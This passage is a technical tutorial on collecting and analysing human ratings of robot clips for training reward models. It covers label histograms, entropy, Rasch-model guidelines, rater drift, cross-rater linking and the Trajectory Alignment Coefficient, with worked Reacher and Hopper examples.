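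Parducci developed his theory from experiments with simple stimuli such as squares of different sizes, and how strongly it applies to robot clips is an open question. If it holds there, raters will spread their labels more evenly than they would with fixed thresholds, and two people who see different mixes of clips will appear to differ in leniency. Giving everyone the same clips, as Kharyal and colleagues did, avoids that false difference. When people rate clips during training, the mix improves as the policy does, so a clip of the same quality would gradually get lower ratings. Keeping some old clips in every batch would slow this decline.

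A researcher can also choose clips to improve the reward model. In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues trained several reward models and picked the clips on which the models' predictions varied most. When R4 learns during training, it draws a third of its clips from the 30 per cent of the 50 latest trajectories with the highest predicted returns, which is nearly the share they would get by chance. The next step favours high predicted returns more strongly, because half the clips are the segments with the highest predicted return in their trajectory.

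The model may learn more per label from clips chosen in these ways, but they are a poor sample for studying the rater. If most of the labels are middling, that may be only because the selection rule favoured middling clips. It helps to draw some clips at random and record which ones they were.

### Letting raters skip

There is a case for letting people skip clips they feel unsure about, as the R4 study did. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the answers, which suggests that people often make up an answer when they have to give one.

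However, skipping can make a rater look more consistent than they are. Suppose a rater has a single boundary and the clips are spread evenly up to two error units on either side of it. If asked to label every clip twice, the rater would give the same answer both times for about 73 per cent of them. If the rater skips every clip within one unit of the boundary, the figure for the remaining clips rises to about 86 per cent. Skipping also removes the clips that show most precisely where the boundary is.

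Raters will also skip some clips because they are good in one respect and bad in another. Labels on these clips are the most useful for teaching the reward model what the rater cares about, and skipping loses them. Different raters also skip different clips, so their histograms no longer describe the same set. Giving raters an "unsure" button but still asking them for a label avoids most of these problems. The analyst can later give the unsure labels less weight or drop them, and check whether doing so changes the result.

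### A collection protocol

For a session of about 150 ratings per person, the following plan is reasonable. The numbers are rules of thumb.

1. Describe the desired behaviour in concrete terms, and ask two or three people to explain it back before the real session.
2. Show everyone the same ten or so practice clips, from the worst behaviour to the best, and discard these ratings.
3. Offer five to seven named classes, or let each rater choose a scale after the practice. Keep it fixed from then on. If a rater has to extend it, show the clips in the old end class again.
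4. Reserve 30 clips for all raters, including a few vignettes, and scatter them through the session. They make it possible to compare histograms.
5. Show 20 clips a second time, at least 30 clips after their first appearance. At the speed White and colleagues measured for two-class ratings, this takes about a minute and a half. If a rater repeats 80 per cent of the labels, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so 20 repeats can expose a careless rater but can't rank careful ones.
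6. Draw half of the remaining 100 clips at random from the whole training run. Choose the other half for the reward model, and record which is which.
7. Provide an "unsure" button alongside the classes, and reserve skipping for videos that don't play or that nobody could judge.
8. Save the order of the clips, the time of each rating, and every skip, revision and change of scale.

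## Reading one rater's label histogram

A histogram of one rater's labels is the quickest check on a set of ratings. It requires only the labels, so it also works on ratings someone else collected, such as those Kharyal and colleagues released from the R4 study.

Each rater needs a separate histogram. *Combining and Splitting Categories* (Wright and Linacre, 1992) discusses an old dataset in which three people rated creativity from 1 to 9. Their 105 ratings together give the counts 4, 4, 25, 8, 31, 6, 21, 3 and 3. These go up and down because one person used only odd numbers, another used the odd numbers and one even number, and the third avoided both ends of the scale. Nobody used more than seven of the nine categories, and the combined histogram doesn't match how any one of them used the scale.

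### What to compute

For each rater, an analyst can work through five steps:

1. Count the classes the rater used. If the labels are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, or run from −1 to 4, renumber them from 0 in the same order and keep a copy of the originals.
2. List the singleton classes, and any empty classes between the lowest and highest labels.
3. Find the share of clips in the largest class.
4. Calculate the entropy and the effective number of classes.
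5. Compare the first half of the session with the second.

Entropy measures how hard it is to guess the label of a clip picked at random. If p(k) is the share of clips in class k, then

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k),

where the sum runs over the classes the rater used. This is the same quantity as the bits per rating in earlier sections, but with natural logarithms instead of base 2. The effective number of classes is exp(H), which is the number of equally full classes that would give the same entropy.

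Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, recommends this conversion to ecologists, who use entropy to describe how many species live in a place. A community of 16 equally common species has an entropy of 4 bits and a community of eight has 3 bits, but most people would call the first twice as diverse. The effective numbers, 16 and 8, match that judgment. The effective number would also double if a rater split every class into two equal halves, however uneven the classes were.

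Jost also compares exp(H), which weights each class by its share, with two alternatives. A plain count of classes gives a class with one clip as much weight as a class with 40. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives extra weight to the classes with the most clips.

### Two raters of the same 100 clips

Suppose Rater A and Rater B each label the same 100 clips on a scale of their own choosing. The cumulative columns show how many clips are in each class or below it.

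| Class | Rater A | Cumulative | Rater B | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 38 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 31 | 69 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 87 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 99 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 25 | 45 |
| 5 | – | – | 30 | 75 |
| 6 | – | – | 15 | 90 |
| 7 | – | – | 6 | 96 |
| 8 | – | – | 3 | 99 |
| 9 | – | – | 1 | 100 |

The first four steps give these results:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
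| Classes used | 5 | 10 |
| Empty classes | 0 | 0 |
| Singleton classes | 1 (class 4) | 1 (class 9) |
| Share of the largest class | 38% | 30% |
| Entropy H | 1.34 | 1.88 |
| Effective number of classes | 3.8 | 6.5 |

Rater B has twice as many classes as Rater A but only about 1.7 times the effective number, because most of Rater B's clips are in classes 4, 5 and 6.

The effective number does not depend on the order of the classes. A rater who puts half the clips in class 0 and half in class 4 has an effective number of 2, and so does a rater who splits them evenly between classes 2 and 3. The standard deviation of the labels distinguishes these two raters, but it depends on how many classes there are. It is 1.06 for Rater A and 1.65 for Rater B, so Rater B seems to spread the clips more widely. As a share of the distance from the lowest class to the highest, however, it is 27 per cent for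 Rater A and only 18 per cent for Rater B. It is best to look at the bars as well as the summary figures.

### Rare classes

A single clip in a class is weak evidence of how often the rater would use that class. If the 100 clips are a random sample from a much larger collection, the exact 95 per cent interval for the class's true share runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, so the upper end is roughly 200 times the lower. For a class with ten clips, the interval runs from about 4.9 to 17.6 per cent, a ratio of less than four. A class may also be empty by chance. A rater who would use a class for 3 per cent of all clips has about a 5 per cent chance of not using it in a sample of 100.

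Discarding ratings makes this worse. In the R4 study's sample of Reacher ratings, a class that a rater used only once has a 37 per cent chance of being lost, so a rater with three such classes has a 75 per cent chance of losing at least one. An analyst who has all the ratings should therefore draw the histogram before sampling them.

The effective number is much less sensitive to single clips. Without the one clip in the top class, Rater A would have four classes instead of five, but the effective number would fall only from 3.8 to 3.7. Rater B's would fall from 6.5 to 6.3. Approximate 95 per cent intervals are 3.5 to 4.2 for Rater A and 5.6 to 7.6 for Rater B, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to the particular clips they saw. Small samples tend to make the effective number slightly too low, by about 2 per cent for Rater A and 4 or 5 per cent for Rater B.

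### Linacre's guidelines

How many clips does a class need? The usual answer in educational testing is ten, which comes from Linacre (1997), in *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds*. He wrote for people who analyse tests and questionnaires with Rasch models, a family of statistical models in which

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = u − t(k).

Here P(k) is the probability that a clip gets label k, u is the clip's latent quality, and t(k) is the Andrich threshold, the quality at which labels k − 1 and k are equally likely. This definition differs from that of the class boundaries in the earlier threshold model. Linacre describes many people answering the same item, so the clips here correspond to the people and the rater to the item.

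He first asks that higher classes mean more of the quality being measured. The eight guidelines follow:

| | Guideline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every class has at least 10 observations. |
| 2 | The counts form a regular pattern. |
| 3 | Average measured quality rises from each class to the next. |
| 4 | The "outfit mean-square" of each class, which is 1 when labels are as random as the model expects, is below 2. |
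| 5 | The Andrich thresholds rise. |
| 6 | Labels predict quality and quality predicts labels. |
| 7 | Each threshold is at least 1.4 logits (units of log-odds) above the previous one. |
| 8 | Each threshold is less than 5 logits above the previous one. |

You can check only the first two guidelines with a histogram, because the others need an estimate of each clip's quality. The minimum gap of 1.4 in the seventh guideline applies to three classes. For five classes, gaps of 0.8 to 1.0 are enough by Linacre's formula.

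The minimum of ten is needed because an Andrich threshold is roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the counts of two neighbouring classes, so a single clip can change it a lot when one count is small. Between Rater A's classes 3 and 4, it is ln(12/1), or 2.5. If Rater A had put one of the class 3 clips in class 4, it would be ln(11/2), or 1.7. Moving a clip between classes 0 and 1 changes their threshold by only 0.06.

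In *Missing and sparse data considerations*, a help page for his software, Linacre recommends ten only for generalising from a dataset to a population, and adds that even large datasets often fall short. He considers any number acceptable for giving raters feedback or describing one dataset. An analyst can therefore keep the singleton class when describing what Rater A did with these 100 clips, but would have very little evidence for predicting where Rater A would place the top boundary next time.

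For the second guideline, Colvin and Gorgun's *Collapsing Scale Categories* counts a histogram as regular if it is level or has a single peak. Rater A's histogram has one peak at the bottom of the scale and Rater B's has one near the middle, so both meet the guideline. The creativity ratings don't meet it because they have peaks at 3, 5 and 7.

One of Rater A's five classes and six of Rater B's ten fall below the first guideline's minimum of ten clips. That leaves each rater with four classes, so applying the minimum removes most of the apparent difference between them.

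Linacre's usual remedy is to merge neighbouring classes. Merging Rater B's classes 0 to 2 into one class and 7 to 9 into another would give counts of 10, 10, 25, 30, 15 and 10, and would reduce the effective number from 6.5 to 5.4. Merging can go much further. Linacre cites a 2003 study by Smith and colleagues in which 330 schoolchildren rated their confidence in writing on a ten-point scale, but a four-point scale described their answers better. The children who later tried the four-point version produced a similar pattern.

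For robot clips, merging loses more useful information than the number of lost pairs suggests. Rater B's labels distinguish 4,033 of the 4,950 possible pairs of clips, and the merger above loses only 58 of them. But 27 of those 58 pairs are among the ten best clips, and a reward model must distinguish the best behaviour from the merely good if the policy is to keep improving. Linacre himself warns that merging discards information. Wright and Linacre say an analyst should be able to explain why the merged classes represent the same level of quality, and they favour merging differently for each rater where the raters used the scale differently. It is sensible to keep the original labels and check whether merging changes any conclusion.

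### Drift within a session

The fifth step compares the two halves of a session. Suppose Rater A's labels divide like this:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 clips | 14 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Last 50 clips | 24 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.82 |

The average label fell by half a class. To see whether chance could explain this, the analyst can shuffle the 100 labels many times, split them in half each time, and count how often the averages differ by at least 0.5. That happens in about 2 per cent of shuffles, so Rater A probably became stricter.

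This conclusion holds only if the clips appeared in random order and the file keeps the labels in viewing order. If the rater saw the clips in the order the policy produced them, the later clips should be better and the average label should rise. Two matching halves would then suggest that the rater's standards had risen along with the policy.

Changes of this kind happen among exam markers. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed the marking of a 2002 American school exam in English literature. Over time, some markers changed how they used the scale and others became more or less accurate.

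Comparing the first and second halves of a rater's labels can miss a lot, however. With 50 clips in each half, the averages have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations of the labels before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A rater who becomes stricter and then relaxes may also produce two matching halves. More elaborate methods often miss some kinds of drift too. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford ran simulations and fairly reliably detected raters who had moved towards the middle or the ends of the scale, but they detected the effects of practice and fatigue more than half the time only when those effects were very large.

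Clips that the rater labels twice are better evidence, because their quality can't have changed, but the measured agreement also depends on which clips were repeated. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example with two classes, high and low. Items first scored high are scored high again 90 per cent of the time, and items first scored low are scored low again 60 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the repeated items scored high the first time, the two sets of scores agree on 84 per cent of items, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.50. If 90 per cent of them scored high, agreement rises to 87 per cent but kappa falls to 0.41, even though the scoring is the same.

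Their solution is to group the repeated items by first score and examine each group separately. For someone rating robot clips, the analyst would compare the first and second labels of the clips first labelled 0, then of those first labelled 1, and so on. If most of the labels that changed went down, the rater has probably become stricter. If about as many went up as down, ordinary inconsistency is the simpler explanation. With 20 repeats spread over five classes, there are only about four per class, so this method can reveal only large changes.

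### Matching cumulative shares

Rater A's 3 and Rater B's 3 don't mean the same thing. If both raters put the clips in the same order from worst to best, we can use the cumulative counts to match their classes. Researchers who compare test scores call this equipercentile linking.

Rater A's class 0 contains the worst 38 clips. Rater B's classes 0 to 3 contain the worst 20 and class 4 the next 25, so Rater A's lowest boundary falls inside Rater B's class 4, with 18 of its 25 clips below the boundary. Doing the same for the other boundaries gives:

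| Rater A's class | Clips | Where they are on Rater B's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | All of classes 0 to 3, and the worst 18 of class 4 |
| 1 | 31 | The best 7 of class 4, and the worst 24 of class 5 |
| 2 | 18 | The best 6 of class 5, and the worst 12 of class 6 |
| 3 | 12 | The best 3 of class 6, and all of classes 7 and 8 |
| 4 | 1 | Class 9 |

Rater A's 3 therefore corresponds roughly to Rater B's 7, while Rater B's 3 corresponds to Rater A's 0.

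The table can't translate every label. Of the 25 clips that Rater B labelled 4, Rater A would label most 0 but seven 1, and Rater B's labels don't show which seven. Using the most likely translation for each class (0 to 4 become 0, 5 becomes 1, 6 becomes 2, 7 and 8 become 3, and 9 becomes 4) gives Rater A's label for 84 of the 100 clips. No translation can do better, even though the raters agree perfectly about the order.

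The method is less precise if the raters saw different clips. If each had rated a separate random sample of 100 clips from the same collection, the difference between their cumulative shares would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points near Rater A's lowest boundary. That boundary could then fall anywhere from the lower part of Rater B's class 4 to the lower part of class 5.

The calculation assumes that both raters order the clips alike, and the histograms can't show whether they do. Two raters might each put 20 clips in each of five classes, with one favoring fast movement and the other slow. Their histograms would match exactly, so the method would equate each class with the other rater's class of the same number, even though one rater's best clips would be the other's worst.

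### What a histogram leaves out

A histogram shows how many clips got each label, but not which clips got which label. If someone shuffled Rater A's 100 labels among the clips at random, every figure in the first four steps would stay the same, but the labels would be useless for training a reward model.

A flat histogram therefore doesn't prove that the rater was careful. Someone who ignores the videos and presses five keys at random will put about 20 clips in each class and have an effective number close to 5, higher than Rater A's. A careful rater's histogram can also be flat, either because the clips are evenly spread or because people tend to use each label about equally often, as range-frequency theory predicts.

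An uneven histogram may reflect uneven clips, like those for Reacher, rather than poor work by the rater. People who study exam marking account for this in their definitions. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, say that a marker overuses the middle of the scale only if the scores vary less than expected, given how much the performances vary. They note that there is usually no suitable standard for judging the plain standard deviation of a marker's scores, but in their simulations it was among the better ways to rank markers by this tendency, and more consistent than a widely used statistic from Rasch models. A histogram can therefore help an analyst decide whose ratings to examine first.

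### The shared-clip test

Comparing raters on clips they have all seen separates scale use from clip quality. If Rater A and Rater B watched the same 100 videos, differences in clip quality can't explain why Rater A put 38 of them in the bottom class and Rater B put only two there.

The test also works when only some of the clips are shared. Suppose Rater A had rated 30 shared clips and 70 that nobody else saw, and had put four of the shared clips (13 per cent) and 34 of the others (49 per cent) in class 0. If the two sets were mixed together in the rating order, the clips that only Rater A saw were probably worse, so most of the histogram's skew toward class 0 comes from the clips rather than from how Rater A uses the scale. Only Rater A's histogram for the 30 shared clips can be fairly compared with Rater B's.

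Statistical models can use the same idea to estimate each rater's habits. *rscaleUsage*, an R function by McCulloch and Rossi, estimates a shift and a stretch for each survey respondent from questions that everyone answered. Its documentation includes a warning against using it with only a few questions. The function also assumes that everyone had the same number of answer options, which rules out scales that raters chose for themselves. In simulations by Wind and Jones (2018), which Linacre cites, a small shared set worsened the estimates for raters more than those for the people or tasks being rated, though the rater estimates remained fairly reliable.

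Even when two raters label the same clips, the analyst has to compare their labels clip by clip to see whether they value the same things. If Rater A and Rater B order the clips alike and make no errors, both give different labels to the two clips in 3,257 of the 4,950 pairs, and they never rank a pair in opposite orders. If their labels were unrelated, they would disagree on the order of about half the pairs that both distinguish. Real raters should fall between these two cases.

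Some of those reversals will be mistakes, and the clips that each rater labelled twice give an idea of how many. If Rater A and Rater B each reverse 9 per cent of their own distinguished pairs from one viewing to the next, a similar rate between the two raters doesn't require any difference in values. If each reverses only 2 per cent of their own pairs but 9 per cent of the other's, there is a more lasting difference between them. It could come from drift, if they saw the clips in different orders, or from what they value. Watching the clips in the reversed pairs may show which, for instance if Rater A consistently prefers the ones with smoother movement.

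Two raters with few reversals between them may still have different values. When the clips come from one training run, several qualities often improve together. For example, a robot arm that reaches its target more often may also move more smoothly, so a rater who cares about reaching the target and one who cares about smoothness will rank most clips alike. They will disagree only on clips where those qualities conflict.

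## Comparing returns within each label

A histogram can't show whether a rater gave the better labels to the better clips. When the clips come from a simulator, an analyst can check this by grouping one rater's clips by label and plotting the distribution of environment returns in each group. Kharyal and colleagues drew this plot for every participant in the R4 study.

The plot shows how closely a rater's labels follow the return. A poor match may not mean the ratings are poor, because the rater may value something the return doesn't measure.

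### Summarising the plot

Suppose a rater labels ten Reacher clips from 0 to 2. Reacher returns are negative, and a return closer to zero is better.

| Label | Environment returns | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30, −22, −14 | −22 |
| 1 | −18, −12, −10, −7 | −11 |
| 2 | −13, −8, −5 | −8 |

The simplest check is whether the median return rises with the label, as it does here. Linacre's third guideline is a similar check that uses measured quality instead of the environment return.

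To measure how much two classes overlap, which medians don't show, we can pair every clip in one class with every clip in the other and count how often the clip from the higher class has the higher return. Class 1 clips have the higher return in 11 of the 12 pairs with class 0 clips (92 per cent), but class 2 clips have it in only eight of the 12 pairs with class 1 clips (67 per cent). A result near 50 per cent would mean that the choice between the two labels had little to do with the return. Judged by return, this rater separates poor clips from middling ones better than middling clips from good ones.

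A rank correlation combines all the classes in one number. Let P be the number of pairs of clips that the labels and the returns put in the same order, and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. Here P is 28 and Q is 5, and the other 12 pairs have equal labels. A version of Kendall's rank correlation called tau-b allows for such ties:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs with equal returns but different labels, and Y counts the pairs with equal labels but different returns. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the example it is 23/√(33 × 45), or 0.60.

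Ties keep τ below 1 even if the labels follow the return perfectly. The highest possible value in the example is √(33/45), or 0.86. For the two raters in the previous section, the highest values are 0.85 for Rater A and 0.90 for Rater B, so Rater B could score higher just by using more classes. Dividing P − Q by P + Q avoids this limit and gives 0.70 in the example. But that measure favours raters with few classes, because it leaves out the close pairs that they tie.

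A simulated rater with the same histogram as the human rater would label the worst three of these ten clips 0, the next four 1 and the best three 2. The human rater's labels differ from these on the four clips with returns of −18, −14, −13 and −7.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Researchers also use tau-b to evaluate reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compute the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well two rankings of the same trajectories agree. One is a person's ranking, and the other orders the trajectories by their returns under a proposed reward function.

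Their example is a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A fourth option is a gamble that ends in a safe drive 90 per cent of the time and a crash 10 per cent of the time, so its expected return is 4. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings disagree on one of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

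In this example, the reward function is wrong and the person is right. TAC measures the reward function against the person's ranking, but people who look at a plot of returns by label may instead judge the labels by the returns. The formula gives the same number either way, so it can't show whether the reward function or the person is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that TAC can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe.

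TAC also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. If the trajectories are too similar, the ranking may not show where the person and the reward function disagree. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using trajectories with clearly different behaviour, which they produced by partially training agents on different reward functions. In a small grid world, TAC scores based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200. A robot can move in many more ways, so 12 trajectories may not be enough for robot tasks.

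Two user studies suggest that TAC helps people design rewards. In the 2025 paper's study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 93 per cent of the time when they could see TAC, and 65 per cent when they saw only the reward functions. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with the tuned reward functions landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the practitioner had seen TAC, and in 20 per cent if not.

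Neither study tested how TAC's usefulness changes when the expert makes more mistakes. The first generated its "expert" ranking from the task's performance measure, and the second relied on the choices of one of its authors.

### What the R4 plots show

Kharyal and colleagues found that participants often gave different labels to clips with similar environment returns. A simulated rater does this only when one of its thresholds lies between the two returns. The paper doesn't report medians or rank correlations for the participants' labels, so it is hard to say how much the classes overlapped or whose overlapped most.

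Kharyal and colleagues suggest two explanations for how human ratings differ from simulated ones. In the main text, they say the different labels highlight the value of human feedback for capturing preferences that the environment reward misses. In the appendix, they report that simulated ratings led to slightly better policies than human ratings did, which they think is probably because simulated ratings contain no human noise.

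Both explanations may be partly right, but the difference between the policies is weak evidence of noise. The researchers measured performance by environment return, which is also what the simulated rater uses to choose its labels. Ratings from a person who made no mistakes but cared about something else would probably also produce a policy with a lower environment return.

### What the return leaves out

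According to the *Reacher* page of Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, the reward at each step is minus the distance between the fingertip and the target, minus 0.1 times the squared size of the torques (the turning forces at the joints). The R4 study's instructions were to prefer slow, controlled movement, which the torque penalty captures only partly. An arm can swing quickly after one early push and incur a small penalty, while an arm that brakes hard incurs a larger one even though it is slowing down. A careful rater could therefore give different labels to two clips with the same return.

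The returns in the R4 dataset suggest that the researchers' version of Reacher penalised torque with a weight above 0.1. At a weight of 0.1, the torque penalty can lower the return of a 50-step clip by at most 10 points. The arm can reach about 0.21 metres and the target is at most 0.2 metres from the arm's base, so the distance penalty can lower the return by at most about 21 more points. The lowest possible return would then be about −31, but the lowest in the dataset is −45.03.

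A torque penalty with a weight of 1, as in the older OpenAI Gym code, would explain this. Random torques would then lower a clip's return by about 33 points on average, so the differences among the worst clips may depend more on torque than on distance from the target. Raters see only the resulting movement and may judge these clips quite differently.

The target's position also affects the return. The target appears in a random place, so the arm sometimes starts close to it and loses few points on the way. A rater judging how well the arm moves may give no credit for this luck.

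Hopper has a different problem, because its clips vary in length. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper* page, the robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny torque penalty. A robot that stands still for 200 steps earns about 200 points. So does a robot that moves forward at three metres per second and falls after 50 steps. The R4 study's guidance on good hopping didn't cover standing still without falling, so two careful raters could easily disagree about which of these clips is better.

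To see how much clip length matters, an analyst can redo the plot using only clips that lasted the full 200 steps. Dividing each return by the clip's length works less well because it removes the credit for staying upright. The robot that fell would then score 4 per step, while the one that stood still would score 1.

### Drift and small classes

If a rater's standards change, the returns in different classes can overlap even if the rater makes no mistakes. Suppose a rater sorts clips into two classes by return alone, and halfway through the session their boundary moves from half a standard deviation below the average return to half a standard deviation above it. If the returns follow a normal distribution, 19 per cent of the labels will differ from those of a simulated rater that divides the clips at the median return. Separate histograms for the two halves of the session would show no overlap.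 The drift would also be visible in them, because the share of clips in the top class would fall from 69 to 31 per cent.

Small classes make the plot unreliable. Suppose two neighbouring classes contain ten clips each and the rater's choice between them is unrelated to return. The clip from the higher class should have the higher return in 50 per cent of pairs, but the standard error is 13 percentage points, so results from about 24 to 76 per cent could easily be due to chance. For the single clip at the top of Rater A's scale and the 12 clips in the class below, the standard error is 31 points, so a mediocre return for that single clip is hardly evidence against the rater.

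### Why the plot cannot separate values from error

Even with plenty of clips and no drift, raters with different values can produce the same plot as raters who make mistakes. For example, suppose two people each label half the clips 0 (bad) and half 1 (good), and the returns follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from their average.

Rater V never makes a mistake but values a latent quality u rather than the return. This quality also has a standard normal distribution, and its correlation with the return is 0.8. V labels a clip 1 if u is above 0.

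Rater E values only the return but misjudges it. Each time they watch a clip, their estimate is the return plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75. They label the clip 1 if the estimate is above 0.

A rater's label goes against the return when a clip with an above-median return gets a 0 or a clip with a below-median return gets a 1. If two normally distributed quantities have correlation ρ, they fall on opposite sides of their medians with probability arccos(ρ)/π. For Rater V, the probability is arccos(0.8)/π, or 20.5 per cent.

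Rater E's impression of a clip has a variance of 1 + 0.75², or 1.5625, so its standard deviation is 1.25 and its correlation with the return is 1/1.25, also 0.8. Rater E's labels go against the return in 20.5 per cent of clips too.

The whole plot matches, because at every return both raters are equally likely to give each label. For a clip with return g, Rater V's latent quality is 0.8g + 0.6w, where w is everything else they care about and has a standard normal distribution. Rater V therefore labels the clip 1 with probability Φ(0.8g/0.6), which equals Φ(g/0.75). Rater E labels it 1 when g plus the error is above 0, which also has probability Φ(g/0.75).

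For example, among clips with a return one standard deviation above average, both raters label 9 per cent as 0. Rater V dislikes those particular clips, perhaps because the arm moves too fast, and will still dislike them tomorrow. Rater E has a 9 per cent chance of mislabelling any clip with that return, and will mislabel different clips tomorrow.

Every summary of the plot is also the same for both raters. A clip labelled 1 has a higher return than a clip labelled 0 in 88 per cent of pairs, and τ is 0.54 out of a possible 0.71. Collecting more clips would only make the two plots more alike. Adding more classes wouldn't distinguish the raters either, because Rater E's impressions, divided by 1.25, have exactly the same relationship to the return as Rater V's.

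The argument doesn't depend on normal distributions. Any rater who never errs still gives each label with some frequency at each level of return. Someone who picked labels at random with those same probabilities would produce the same plot.

The number of classes changes how bad the overlap looks. If Rater V or Rater E used ten equally full classes, a clip from the sixth class would have a higher return than one from the fifth only about 59 per cent of the time, yet τ would rise to about 0.61. Comparing the overlap of a person who used four classes with that of a person who used 12 is therefore misleading, though a reader of the R4 plots might be tempted to do so.

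### Rating the same clips twice

Labelling the same clips twice distinguishes Rater V from Rater E. Rater V gives every clip the same label both times. Rater E's two impressions of a clip have a correlation of 0.64 (1/1.5625), so their label changes for 27.9 per cent of clips (arccos(0.64)/π). If Rater E labelled 20 randomly chosen clips twice, five or six labels would change on average, and the chance of no changes is about 1 in 700.

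Real people probably have some of both raters' traits. Let d be the share of labels that go against the return, and c the share that change when the rater sees the clip again. Under the same assumptions, with two equally full classes, the correlation between what the rater values and the return is

ρ = cos(πd) / √cos(πc).

A rater with d = 20.5 per cent and c = 21 per cent has a correlation of 0.9, so both values and error contribute to the overlap. But it would take about 300 repeats to distinguish this rater's change rate of 21 per cent from Rater E's 28 per cent. With 20 repeats, an analyst can find out whether error accounts for much of the overlap, but can't measure its contribution precisely.

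The same person can give very different scores to similar language model replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges in PRISM where one person had scored both. In 136 of these pairs (20 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving a simple greeting and offer of help 10, 50 and 100. These rates may not apply to robot clips, and the R4 study didn't collect repeat ratings.

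Repeats have limits too:

- Raters may remember a clip and repeat their earlier label. If Rater E remembered half of the repeated clips, only 14 per cent of the labels would change, and the formula would give a correlation of 0.84 instead of 1. The analyst would then mistake some of Rater E's errors for different values.
- Raters may make the same mistake twice. A full Hopper clip covers only 1.6 seconds of simulated time at Gymnasium's default settings, so unless the interface slows the video down, a rater could mistake a stumble for a hop on both viewings. Asking the rater what they saw, or showing the clip more slowly, may reveal this.
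- A changed label isn't always a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 once and 54 another time. They think the answer may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A clip of an arm that moves smoothly but misses the target could divide a rater's opinion in the same way.
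- Drift also changes labels, although mostly in one direction.

### What a second rater adds

Comparing the labels that two people gave the same clips can show whether they share a preference that the return misses. The table gives three situations that produce identical plots of returns by label. In the second row, each rater's values have a correlation of 0.8 with the return, but the two raters' other preferences are unrelated to each other.

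| Situation | Labels against the return | Labels changed on a repeat | Labels that differ between the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters share values that differ from the return, and make no errors | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The raters' values differ from the return and from each other, and they make no errors | 20.5% | 0% | 27.9% |
| Both raters value only the return, and make independent errors | 20.5% | 27.9% | 27.9% |

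If two raters' labels are related only through the return, the raters will disagree on 27.9 per cent of clips. A much lower rate suggests that both are responding to something else they can see in the clips. A rate near 27.9 per cent fits both the second and third rows, so it is ambiguous without repeats.

The R4 dataset allows a version of this test because everyone who rated a task saw the same clips. An analyst could pick pairs of clips with nearly equal returns and count how often two raters agree about which is better, leaving out pairs that either rater tied. If they agree much more than half the time, they probably share a preference that the return doesn't measure.

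The released files also contain the states and actions in each clip, so an analyst can check directly for a preference for slow movement. According to Gymnasium, Reacher's state includes each joint's speed and the fingertip's position relative to the target. If slower clips tend to get higher labels than faster clips with similar returns, the overlap isn't all error. It would still be unclear how much of this preference was the participants' own, because the instructions told them to prefer slow movement.

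Raters can also agree because they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful annotation work may gradually change what people prefer. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements could shift in the same direction, and neither averaging their labels nor checking their agreement would remove the shift. The paper proposes ways to test this hypothesis but reports no results. People rating a robot's movements could all make the same mistake for a simpler reason, such as a camera angle that hides part of the movement.

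### When labels follow the return closely

Little overlap doesn't prove that a rater is careful. Suppose that 50 of 100 Hopper clips end in an early fall, the other 50 last the full 200 steps, and every full-length clip has a higher return than every fall. A rater labels all the falls 0, then tosses a coin to label each full-length clip 1 or 2.

Among pairs with different labels, the clip with the higher label would have the higher return about 90 per cent of the time, and τ would be about 0.64. Both figures are better than those for Rater V, who made no mistakes. Yet the labels contain no information about which full-length clip is best, which is what the policy needs to learn once it has stopped falling. Comparing classes 1 and 2 separately would show this, because the result would be close to 50 per cent.

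The labels may also follow the return only on the clips in this dataset. The R4 clips for each task came from a single training run, in which smoothness and accuracy may have improved together. A policy trained on ratings from someone who cares only about smooth movement might never learn to reach the target, and the original plot might not have revealed this problem in advance. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues recommended using clips from agents trained on different reward functions, which would make such a mismatch easier to find.

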